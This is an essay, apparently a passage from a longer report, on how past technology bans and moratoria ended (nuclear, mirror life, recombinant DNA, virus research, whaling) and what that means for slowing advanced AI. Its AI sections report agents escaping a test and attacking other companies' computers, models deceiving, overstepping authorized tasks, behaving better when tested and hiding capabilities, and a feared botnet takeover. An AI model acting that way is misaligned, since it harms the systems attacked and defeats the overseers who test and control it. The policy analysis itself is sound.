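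For centuries, investors in England did not invest in mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Unlike the supposed Ottoman ban on printing, a legend that outsiders believed, this false belief did delay a technology.

Maas warns that such cases are easy to overlook in hindsight. People remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget the proposals that nobody built. When they do remember one, they tend to assume that it could never have worked, because otherwise governments would have raced to build it. He therefore considers his list an undercount.

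Maas's list has its own bias, however, since anyone who searches for restraint will find many projects that ended because they were expensive or useless. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were risky but also impractical. Historians dispute another of his examples, the 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, because Japanese hunters and lords kept large numbers of guns. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate, and says that restraint appeared to come from genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases. Those cases are enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, but they don't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has a full count of the attempts.

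### What a ban can cost: nuclear power in Germany

A successful ban can still be a mistake. Germany had planned since 2002 to give up nuclear power, but in 2010 it extended the lives of its reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered a three-month halt at its oldest plants, then made those closures permanent and set a deadline for the rest. The last three reactors shut in April 2023. Operators are dismantling the plants, so repealing the law would not bring them back.

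The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of the first years of Germany's nuclear phase-out. They used hourly records from power plants to train a model that predicted how much each plant would produce under given conditions, such as demand and fuel prices. They then compared actual production with a simulation in which Germany kept its reactors running. Coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They used earlier research on air pollution and health to estimate how many deaths the extra pollution caused, and put a monetary value on them.

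Their 2019 working paper estimated about 1,100 additional deaths and a cost of about $12 billion a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion. Deaths from air pollution made up most of the cost in both versions.

The main dispute is over what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors. The model assumes that wind and solar power would have grown just as much. Supporters of the exit argue that closing the reactors helped build the political coalition that paid for renewable energy, so without the closures Germany might have had fewer wind turbines. German coal use also fell over the decade, though according to the paper it would have fallen faster if the reactors had stayed open. The death toll is also a statistical estimate. It depends on how harmful small increases in pollution are, and no one can identify the individual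 victims.

Critics can also say that the estimate undervalues the accident risk that the exit removed. As a rough check, suppose a severe accident cost €200 billion, which is close to what Japan's government has expected Fukushima to cost. The exit, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, would then break even if it removed a yearly accident risk of between 1.5 and 4 percent. Reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors together had a risk of about 0.26 percent a year, between a sixth and a sixteenth of the break-even level. A much costlier accident would change the result, but the conclusion that the exit did more harm than good looks sound for those years.

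The harm from Germany's nuclear ban came from what replaced the reactors. If Germany had closed its coal plants first, the ban would have killed far fewer people. The harm from any prohibition depends on what people do instead.

### Mirror life: banning something that doesn't exist

Many of life's molecules are chiral, meaning they have two mirror-image forms that, like left and right gloves, cannot replace each other. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life because every molecule would have to flip at once, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

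Some scientists wanted to create mirror bacteria. In 2019, the U.S. National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to design mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*), and Chinese and European funders supported related work. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had once hoped to create mirror bacteria, published a warning in *Science*. Most of them had at first been skeptical of the danger.

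*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked in the body. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and in experiments mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them. They might then spread through soil and water like an invasive species and repeatedly infect people, animals and crops.

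The scientists think safeguards would not be enough. Engineers could make the bacteria dependent on a chemical not found in nature, but evolution or human error could undo this safeguard, and another laboratory could deliberately remove it. Doctors might develop new antibiotics for some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and farm.

The benefits look small by comparison. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make them without a living mirror cell. The scientists recommended a conditional prohibition, under which nobody would create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted to stop the production of a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but not other research on mirror molecules.

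The evidence of danger is weaker than the alarm might suggest. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that one critic, Dr. Perrin, thought the warning needed a deeper discussion of how the immune system could respond and which existing drugs might work. Early computer simulations suggest that few antibiotics would work, Ireland reports, but the immune system's response is less certain. Some of the sugars the immune system uses to recognize intruders occur in both mirror forms. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, says researchers could test this fairly easily without building anything dangerous.

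Such experiments may not settle the matter. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* quotes notes from a British government meeting in January 2025, which say that "we won't understand many risks" unless mirror life is created. If so, the condition for lifting the ban may be very hard to meet, because the most direct test is the act that the ban forbids. Little is lost, however, if the ban on mirror life stays in place. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) points out that nuclear weapons already existed and offered a clear advantage when governments began trying to control them, whereas nobody has made mirror bacteria and they seem to have little use.

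Even so, governments have moved slowly. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the warning in September 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In February, WHO accepted in its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that catastrophic harm was plausible. The United States Government (2026) took the firmest step so far on July 20, when a footnote in its policy on high-risk biology barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

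The policy does not make mirror life illegal. Another footnote acknowledges that stopping all American researchers, including privately funded ones, would take a new law. Purely computational design is generally still allowed. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article about the American policy on the Chinese site Huxiu, reported in September that no government had yet legislated a ban and that scientists disagreed about whether one would be wise now.

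The wider policy has also drawn objections because it covers much more than mirror life. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to infectious disease. Huxiu reported that about half of 40 projects suspended in 2025 under an earlier order concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Banning one hypothetical organism disrupts almost no research, but a policy that puts it in the same category as ordinary medical research can disrupt a lot.

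Even supporters of a narrow ban disagree about where it should begin, most sharply over mirror ribosomes, the molecular machines that would assemble mirror proteins. Mirror ribosomes could make drugs easier to produce, but they would also bring researchers closer to making a mirror cell. Fady would prefer that nobody built them, but could accept their use outside cells if researchers promised never to go further.

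There is still time to decide how to respond to mirror life. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), Glickstein and four colleagues at the think tank RAND estimate that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years. Cuéllar and colleagues think a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion could make this happen sooner. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material.

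### How far advanced AI meets the conditions

Bans last most easily when the people who give up a technology lose little or can use something else. Advanced AI doesn't meet these conditions for now, since millions of people use frontier models and Trump sees superintelligence as a race to be won. If Aguirre is right that weaker systems could provide nearly all the benefits, ordinary AI could replace superintelligence as new coolants replaced CFCs. That might satisfy patients and businesses, but not a general who believed that a rival was building the stronger system.

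A ban also needs a clear way to tell what it covers. A CFC can be identified by its chemical formula, and a cloned baby by having the same genes as one existing person. Superintelligence has no comparable test, so the Sanders-Casar bill relies instead on a list of forbidden traits. The dispute over mirror ribosomes involves the same problem of defining what is banned, on a smaller scale.

Only a few companies can train frontier AI models, much as a few companies once made most CFCs, and that would make a ban easier. But their products are far more profitable than mirror bacteria. DuPont supported a ban on CFCs when it had something else to sell, whereas AI companies would be giving up the product they expect to be worth most. Cheating might be easier to detect than it was in the Soviet germ program, because frontier training takes large numbers of specialized chips that inspectors could monitor.

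Maas found that unilateral restraint was easier when a technology needed a long and uncertain effort before it brought any return, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged that all three conditions were absent or weaker for AI. The first is even further from being met today, because developers can earn money from each model while they build a more capable one. Public dislike may now be stronger, judging by the Future of Life Institute's poll. As with mirror life and blinding lasers, nobody yet depends on superintelligence, which should make it easier to prohibit.

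The hardest part of banning superintelligence would be making the ban hold well enough. The ozone layer could survive several years of illegal CFC-11 production, and the world survived a secret Soviet biological weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its strongest opponents believe, a single successful violator could cause a catastrophe. The same may be true of mirror bacteria, but almost nobody has a reason to make them.

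## How have temporary moratoria ended?

People give up less under a moratorium than under a permanent ban because they expect to resume. Some past moratoria ended within months, while others have lasted for decades. The outcome has usually depended on who could end the moratorium and what they wanted. It has often had little to do with whether scientists had answered the question that prompted the moratorium.

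### Recombinant DNA: seven months, then rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried about what altered bacteria might do if they escaped. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumors, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories, who included leaders of the new field, acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

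Their letter contained two versions of the exit condition. Near the beginning, they wanted the halt to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. By the end, they asked only for a halt until "attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and there was "some resolution" of the open questions, which was a much easier condition to meet. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which gave the halt a practical deadline. Nobody could enforce the halt, but *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that every laboratory complied. Paul Berg led the effort, so he is not a neutral source, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account.

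During the halt, three panels sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be. Two British scientists gathered evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. The most useful idea was biological containment, which meant weakening the bacteria so they would die outside the laboratory. But Fredrickson (1991) points out in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the answers would eventually have to come from the most informative experiments, which researchers could not run because they considered them too hazardous.

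About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, in February 1975. On the last morning, the biologist Sydney Brenner asked them to vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed, but four or five people opposed the final statement. One was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions. When he first said so, a colleague asked him what had changed in six months. Little had changed, because the conference had "few data" to go on, as Berg concedes.

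The moratorium therefore ended before anyone had answered its scientific question, but strict rules took its place. The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, adopted the conference's recommendations as interim rules the next day. In June 1976 it replaced them with even stricter guidelines, which still forbade some experiments, according to an NIH press release (1976). Scientists had to conduct the permitted experiments under one of four levels of physical containment, the highest of which required airlocks and showers on exit. For many experiments they also had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

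The evidence on safety arrived later, while research continued. Scientists at a 1977 conference concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, and NIH began to relax the rules at the end of 1978. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), about 80 percent of studies used that strain, and NIH lowered the containment requirements for some of them in January 1980. In 2004, Berg cited hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The guidelines have lasted far longer than the halt. NIH did not propose a full replacement until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

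The activist group Science for the People complained that the researchers were judging their own case, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did get a say. In July 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of local people with no stake in the research heard the evidence and reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, recommending that the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. The council agreed in February 1977, ending a halt that had also lasted seven months.

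### Virus research: lifted, then revived

In 2011 two research groups announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. After an outcry, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. The halt lasted a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that researchers resumed the work a month before the United States published new rules.

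Accidents with anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories led to a second halt. In October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for gain-of-function research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy and declared the pause over. Officials allowed six months for advice and three for writing the policy, but the process took more than three years. The head of a funding agency could exempt urgent projects, and 10 of the 21 affected projects eventually received funding this way, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

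Advisers used the time to compare the risks and benefits of the experiments, and the government then set up a panel to review proposals. NIH ended the pause on December 19, 2017, in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The exit condition had been fully met, but scientists still disagreed about the danger. NIH's director said the new policy was not "a particularly significant change". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called it "a small step forward" but thought a proper review would reject the experiments altogether. Contrary to the point made at Asilomar, he said that some questions could be answered only by dangerous experiments, so a rule allowing such work when no safer method existed would let through the studies that worried him.

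The Covid-19 pandemic made the dispute far more political, because many people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. A stricter American policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump issued an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which blamed the previous administration for lax oversight and required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The order allowed 120 days to produce the new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The policy, the same one that bars funding for mirror organisms, came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

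Trump's order halted the tuberculosis projects. The American Society for Microbiology complained that some of those experiments had been standard and safe for more than 40 years.

The new policy turned part of this temporary halt into a funding ban with no end date. The US government will no longer fund research likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ easier to spread, if the consequences for society could be serious. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Projects that might produce such an outcome, but aren't likely to, can go ahead after review. Their suspension ends once agencies have issued guidance and set up a single review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

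The policy allows 90 days for the review body, but gives the agencies 120 days for their guidance in one passage and 180 in another. On that timetable, the suspension would end between mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. The projects were still on hold in August (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Officials must review the whole policy at least every four years, so even the ban could change. Much of the policy's effect depends on how agencies interpret it, and Lipsitch told reporters that the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

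### Nuclear testing: a collapse and a partial rescue

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a nuclear test ban in Geneva on October 31, 1958. The Americans and British had offered to stop testing for a year from that date if the Soviet Union did the same, and to extend the halt if the talks made progress on inspections. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in early November and then stopped too.

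During the moratorium, negotiators tried to agree on how to detect secret tests. Experts from both sides had agreed in 1958 on a worldwide network of about 180 monitoring stations. New American data then suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed, and an American physicist calculated that a large cavern could muffle a blast. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded frequent visits as spying.

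With the talks stalled, President Dwight Eisenhower let the formal American commitment lapse at the end of 1959 and promised only to give notice before testing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the West did. By then the halt had no end date, no agreed exit condition and no penalty for leaving. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for new tests. He announced the decision publicly at the end of August, and the first test took place on September 1. By early November the Soviet Union had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest man-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet test and atmospheric testing the following spring.

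The halt had lasted two years and ten months, and the Soviet Union was ready to test when it ended. The negotiations still led to a treaty, which the American, British and Soviet governments signed in August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could monitor from outside each other's territory. It left out underground tests because they could not agree how to check for them. Fallout from their tests largely stopped, which had been the most urgent benefit of the moratorium. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The arms race hardly slowed, and the United States and the Soviet Union each set off more bombs after 1963 than before it.

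### Crops and whales: repeated extensions

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in November 2005. Its only condition for ending was an expiry date in November 2010. It never covered field trials or imported food, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. Parliament has extended it repeatedly, most recently in June 2025, and it now runs until the end of 2030.

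The Swiss government's reasons for extending the moratorium have changed. Soon after the vote, it launched a national research program on the risks and benefits of modified plants. It first asked for more time so that scientists could finish "without political pressure", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”*. The scientists reported in 2012 that they had found no evidence that the plants they studied harmed health or the environment, but the moratorium continued. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* gives the later aims as protecting farms that grow unmodified crops and preserving consumers' freedom of choice. In 2025 the government's reason for extending the moratorium was that a law on newer breeding methods was not ready, so letting it expire would leave a legal gap, according to SWI swissinfo.ch.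 A parliamentary committee had proposed extending the moratorium to 2027. The government asked for 2030, and the lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42, as Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reported.

The moratorium on commercial whaling shows how voting rules can keep a halt in place. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess whale stocks by 1990 and consider new limits. Its scientists devised a cautious formula for setting catches, which the commission accepted in 1994. Members then said they would not use the formula until they had agreed on inspections, and they never reached agreement. Changing the limits takes three-quarters of the votes, so a minority can keep the moratorium going indefinitely. Many members had also come to object to killing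 whales at all, so no stock assessment could satisfy them.

Some countries resumed commercial whaling without waiting for the moratorium to end. Norway, which had formally objected to it, resumed in 1993. Iceland resumed in 2006, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to hunt in its own waters. Even so, whalers kill far fewer whales than before the moratorium, and some populations have recovered strongly. Conservationists consider the moratorium's long duration a success.

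### Gene-edited babies: a condition with no judge

A change to the genes of an early embryo can pass to all later generations. In 2015, after a new editing tool, CRISPR, had made such changes much easier, two groups of scientists called for a halt to attempts to create gene-edited babies. That December, the organizers of an international summit in Washington said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad social agreement. They did not call this a moratorium, and they appointed nobody to decide when the conditions had been met.

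The Chinese scientist He Jiankui decided on his own to edit the genes of human embryos, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, though doctors already had safe ways to prevent infection. He had also written his own set of ethical principles, which a journal published that week and later withdrew. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime.

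In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 others, including Berg, proposed a halt with more precise terms. Every country would forbid gene-edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted others, explained why the use was justified and established that its own people broadly agreed. Governments did not adopt the plan. In May 2025, ten years after the first calls for a halt, three organizations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

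### Do temporary halts become permanent?

The moratoria in these cases led to delay more often than to permanent bans. Still, the cases give some support to opponents of a halt, who often warn that temporary measures become permanent.

| Halt | Intended end | Who could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | After one year, unless extended | Any of the three governments | Collapsed after 2 years 10 months |
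| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | After a meeting in early 1975 | The scientists involved | Ended after 7 months, with rules |
| Whaling, 1985–86 | Review by 1990 | Three-quarters of votes cast | Still in force after 40 years |
| Swiss modified crops, 2005 | After five years | Parliament, by not renewing it | Still in force after 21 years |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | After 60 days | The researchers involved | Ended after a year |
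| U.S. virus funding, 2014 | Within a year | The federal government | Ended after 3 years 2 months, with rules |
| U.S. virus funding, 2025 | New policy within 120 days | The federal government | Partly became a standing ban after 14 months |
| Gene-edited babies, 2015 | When safe and widely accepted | Nobody in particular | One known breach, in 2018 |

Seven of these halts had a target date, and only the recombinant DNA moratorium kept to it. A proposed one-year pause would probably last two or three years, if it held at all. But only the whaling and Swiss moratoria have lasted for decades. This is a small collection of famous cases, and it may well leave out brief halts that ended quietly.

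The two long-lived moratoria placed little burden on most of the people who could end them. Few members of the whaling commission hunted whales commercially, and Swiss consumers could buy imported food while scientists ran field trials. The same was true of a later American halt to nuclear testing, which Congress imposed for nine months in 1992. The United States already had data from more than a thousand tests, and it did not conduct another for over three decades. By contrast, the biologists who stopped recombinant DNA experiments badly wanted to restart them.

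Advanced AI looks more like recombinant DNA in this respect, since companies would lose a great deal of money every month that work was halted. That makes a permanent halt less likely, at least at first. A long halt could change this, because people who expect to be idle for ten years find other work and investors put their money elsewhere. Most whaling nations had few whalers left to lobby for a return, though Norway kept its whalers.

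### Do they end before the work is done?

Supporters of permanent bans worry about the opposite, that a moratorium will end while the danger remains. The nuclear test moratorium did end this way. The biologists at Asilomar also resumed work without the evidence they had wanted, but the containment measures they had agreed on made this fairly safe. NIH could start with strict rules and relax them as evidence came in. That approach suited a danger that scientists could confine to a laboratory and study in small steps.

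The Swiss and whaling moratoria, by contrast, continued after scientists finished the research meant to inform the decision. People can learn from research how risky something is and still not want it. A halt justified by a lack of knowledge can therefore continue for other reasons after that knowledge is available, and people who agreed to it on the original terms may reasonably feel cheated.

Berg thought the success of the 1975 Asilomar conference would be hard to repeat. The scientists had raised the alarm themselves, and they settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form. He wrote that later disputes involved economic interests and conflicts over values that a conference could not resolve. Disputes over AI already involve both.

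### Choosing an exit condition

An end date is the easiest condition to check, but it is also easy to move, and it arrives whether or not anyone has done the work the pause was meant to allow time for. The 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months relied mainly on a date, and none of them paused. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would end when officials had staffed a new department and written its rules. The two American pauses on virus research had similar conditions, and both lasted much longer than planned even though the agencies already existed. A new department would probably take longer, and a Congress or president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

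Conditions based on safety address the danger more directly, but someone has to judge whether they have been met. The Statement on Superintelligence, like the 2015 statement on gene editing, sets one test for safety and another for public support, and neither specifies who judges them. A developer confident in its own safety work could declare the safety test passed, much as He Jiankui did. Naming a judge in advance would prevent this, but rivals would then fight over who chose the judge.

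The rule for what happens if nobody acts matters just as much. The Swiss moratorium lapses unless Parliament renews it, whereas the whaling moratorium stays unless a large majority votes to remove it. Automatic expiry is the better default when a mistake would be limited and reversible, because supporters of the halt must keep making their case. If the first serious mistake could be impossible to recover from, a halt should not end just because the legislature is deadlocked. A safer design would keep the halt in place by default but require a named body to publish its findings on fixed dates, each followed by a vote in which a simple majority could lift the halt. The halt might still last too long, but a quarter of the voters could not keep it in place against everyone else.

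## How can a technology continue while its dangers are reduced?

Managed continuation replaces a single decision to stop with many smaller ones, such as whether to train a particular model, who may use it, and what to fix before starting the next. For AI, the main tools are tests whose results have consequences, licenses and outside audits, liability for harm, limits on the pace of development, and defenses that protect people when the other measures fail. Companies and governments tried most of these in 2026, with mixed results.

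### Tests with consequences

Many frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks, which list in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to build and use biological or nuclear weapons. Testers can ask novices to work through a simulation of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. If the model helps too much, the developer adds safeguards or delays the release.

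People who work on AI policy use the term "if-then commitment" for a company's promise to act if its AI reaches a set threshold. According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sixteen companies signed commitments on frontier AI safety at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy points out that people with very different expectations about AI can support if-then commitments, because a company that never reaches a threshold never has to act.

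Companies mostly enforce their own thresholds. California and New York require frontier developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their test results, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. But California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its November 2026 IPO.

A company's own tests can stop a release. OpenAI planned to launch its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the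 delay was short.

In July, OpenAI's safeguards failed when a large group of its agents escaped a test and attacked other companies' computers. The agents were working inside OpenAI, so a safety check just before public release would have come too late. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped internal test environments, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

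Tests can also miss a danger. Testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model may have asked badly, and someone with better prompts or tools may succeed later. Some models can detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. Open Philanthropy warned in early 2025 that tests of AI ability were "not on track" for the role that companies and governments expected them to play.

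Developers can allow for tests that underestimate a model's abilities by setting thresholds well below the point of real danger, repeating the tests and watching how people use the model after release. A wide margin helps when the underestimate is modest, although it also delays a larger number of harmless models. It helps much less if a model deliberately hides what it can do.

### Licenses and outside auditors

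Under a licensing system, the maker has to show that a product is safe enough, whereas a regulator would otherwise usually have to show that it is dangerous. The Sanders-Casar bill would put advanced AI under such a system after its pause. An audit is a weaker measure because the auditor examines the company and reports, but someone else has to act on the findings.

The United States has begun with audits. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House said in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Breaking the commitments could embarrass a company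 but would carry no legal penalty in itself.

Anthropic has gone further by giving "embedded evaluators" from three outside organizations much the same access to its models as employees have. One of the three, the nonprofit METR, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the increase came from using AI to build AI. Outsiders would have struggled to work this out from the finished products.

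Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political communication scholar David Karpf rejects the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's later proposals would answer much of this objection by giving government or licensed testers the power to block a model. But Congress has not enacted them, so for now an evaluator who finds a serious problem at Anthropic can report it but cannot make the company stop.

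Official approval can fail too, even in civil aviation, where regulators have decades of experience with it. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about a new flight-control system. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft. An AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on the company, since the people who best understand a new model usually work for its developer.

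Rules can also go out of date. Lawfare warned that many American AI bills treat the technology as static and use definitions that may not capture future models. A regulator with the power to update its own tests could avoid this problem, but legislators would then be approving rules that had not yet been written.

Licensing can also shield established companies from new rivals. To address this, Amodei proposes applying the rules only to companies at or near the frontier. A small firm would be exempt until it caught up.

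### Making developers pay for harm

Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring officials to predict what will go wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI regulations should not shield them from lawsuits. Injured people and courts enforce liability, and insurers can strengthen it by demanding precautions, as they did before the first national wiring code.

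Lawsuits work badly when victims cannot trace the harm to its source. A hospital that loses its records to hackers may never learn whether they used an AI model to help write the attack code, or which one.

They also work badly for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it has and no payment could compensate anyone for human extinction. Suppose a company worth $100 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $1 billion, so they have too little reason to prevent it. Insurance can cover some of the gap. When private insurers would not cover the worst possible nuclear accident, the U.S. Congress promised government money and capped what reactor operators could owe. That helped the industry grow but left the public with part of the risk.

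Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often sharply criticizes Anthropic, agrees.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very effectively, so he doubted that researchers could have used the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) compares studying the dangers of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, show many of the faults that researchers need to understand. He argues that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

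Amodei had come to favor slowing AI development for two reasons. First, AI had begun to advance much faster that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, although the July incident did little damage, he thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

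He proposed three steps. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

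The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported on September 6 that Jakub Pachocki held views similar to Amodei's. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed "for much longer". He wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

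On November 30, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for American legislation and describes what Anthropic was already doing. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The table compares each principle, as summarized in Parekh's *AI* (2026), with the closest step Anthropic has taken.

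| Principle | What the law would do | Anthropic's closest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring |
| Testing and auditing | Let government or licensed testers block training or release | Paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
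| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Admitted METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Make developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | Introduced a 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Block models that pass set thresholds without matching gains in safety | Delayed training of its next generation from November to at least January |

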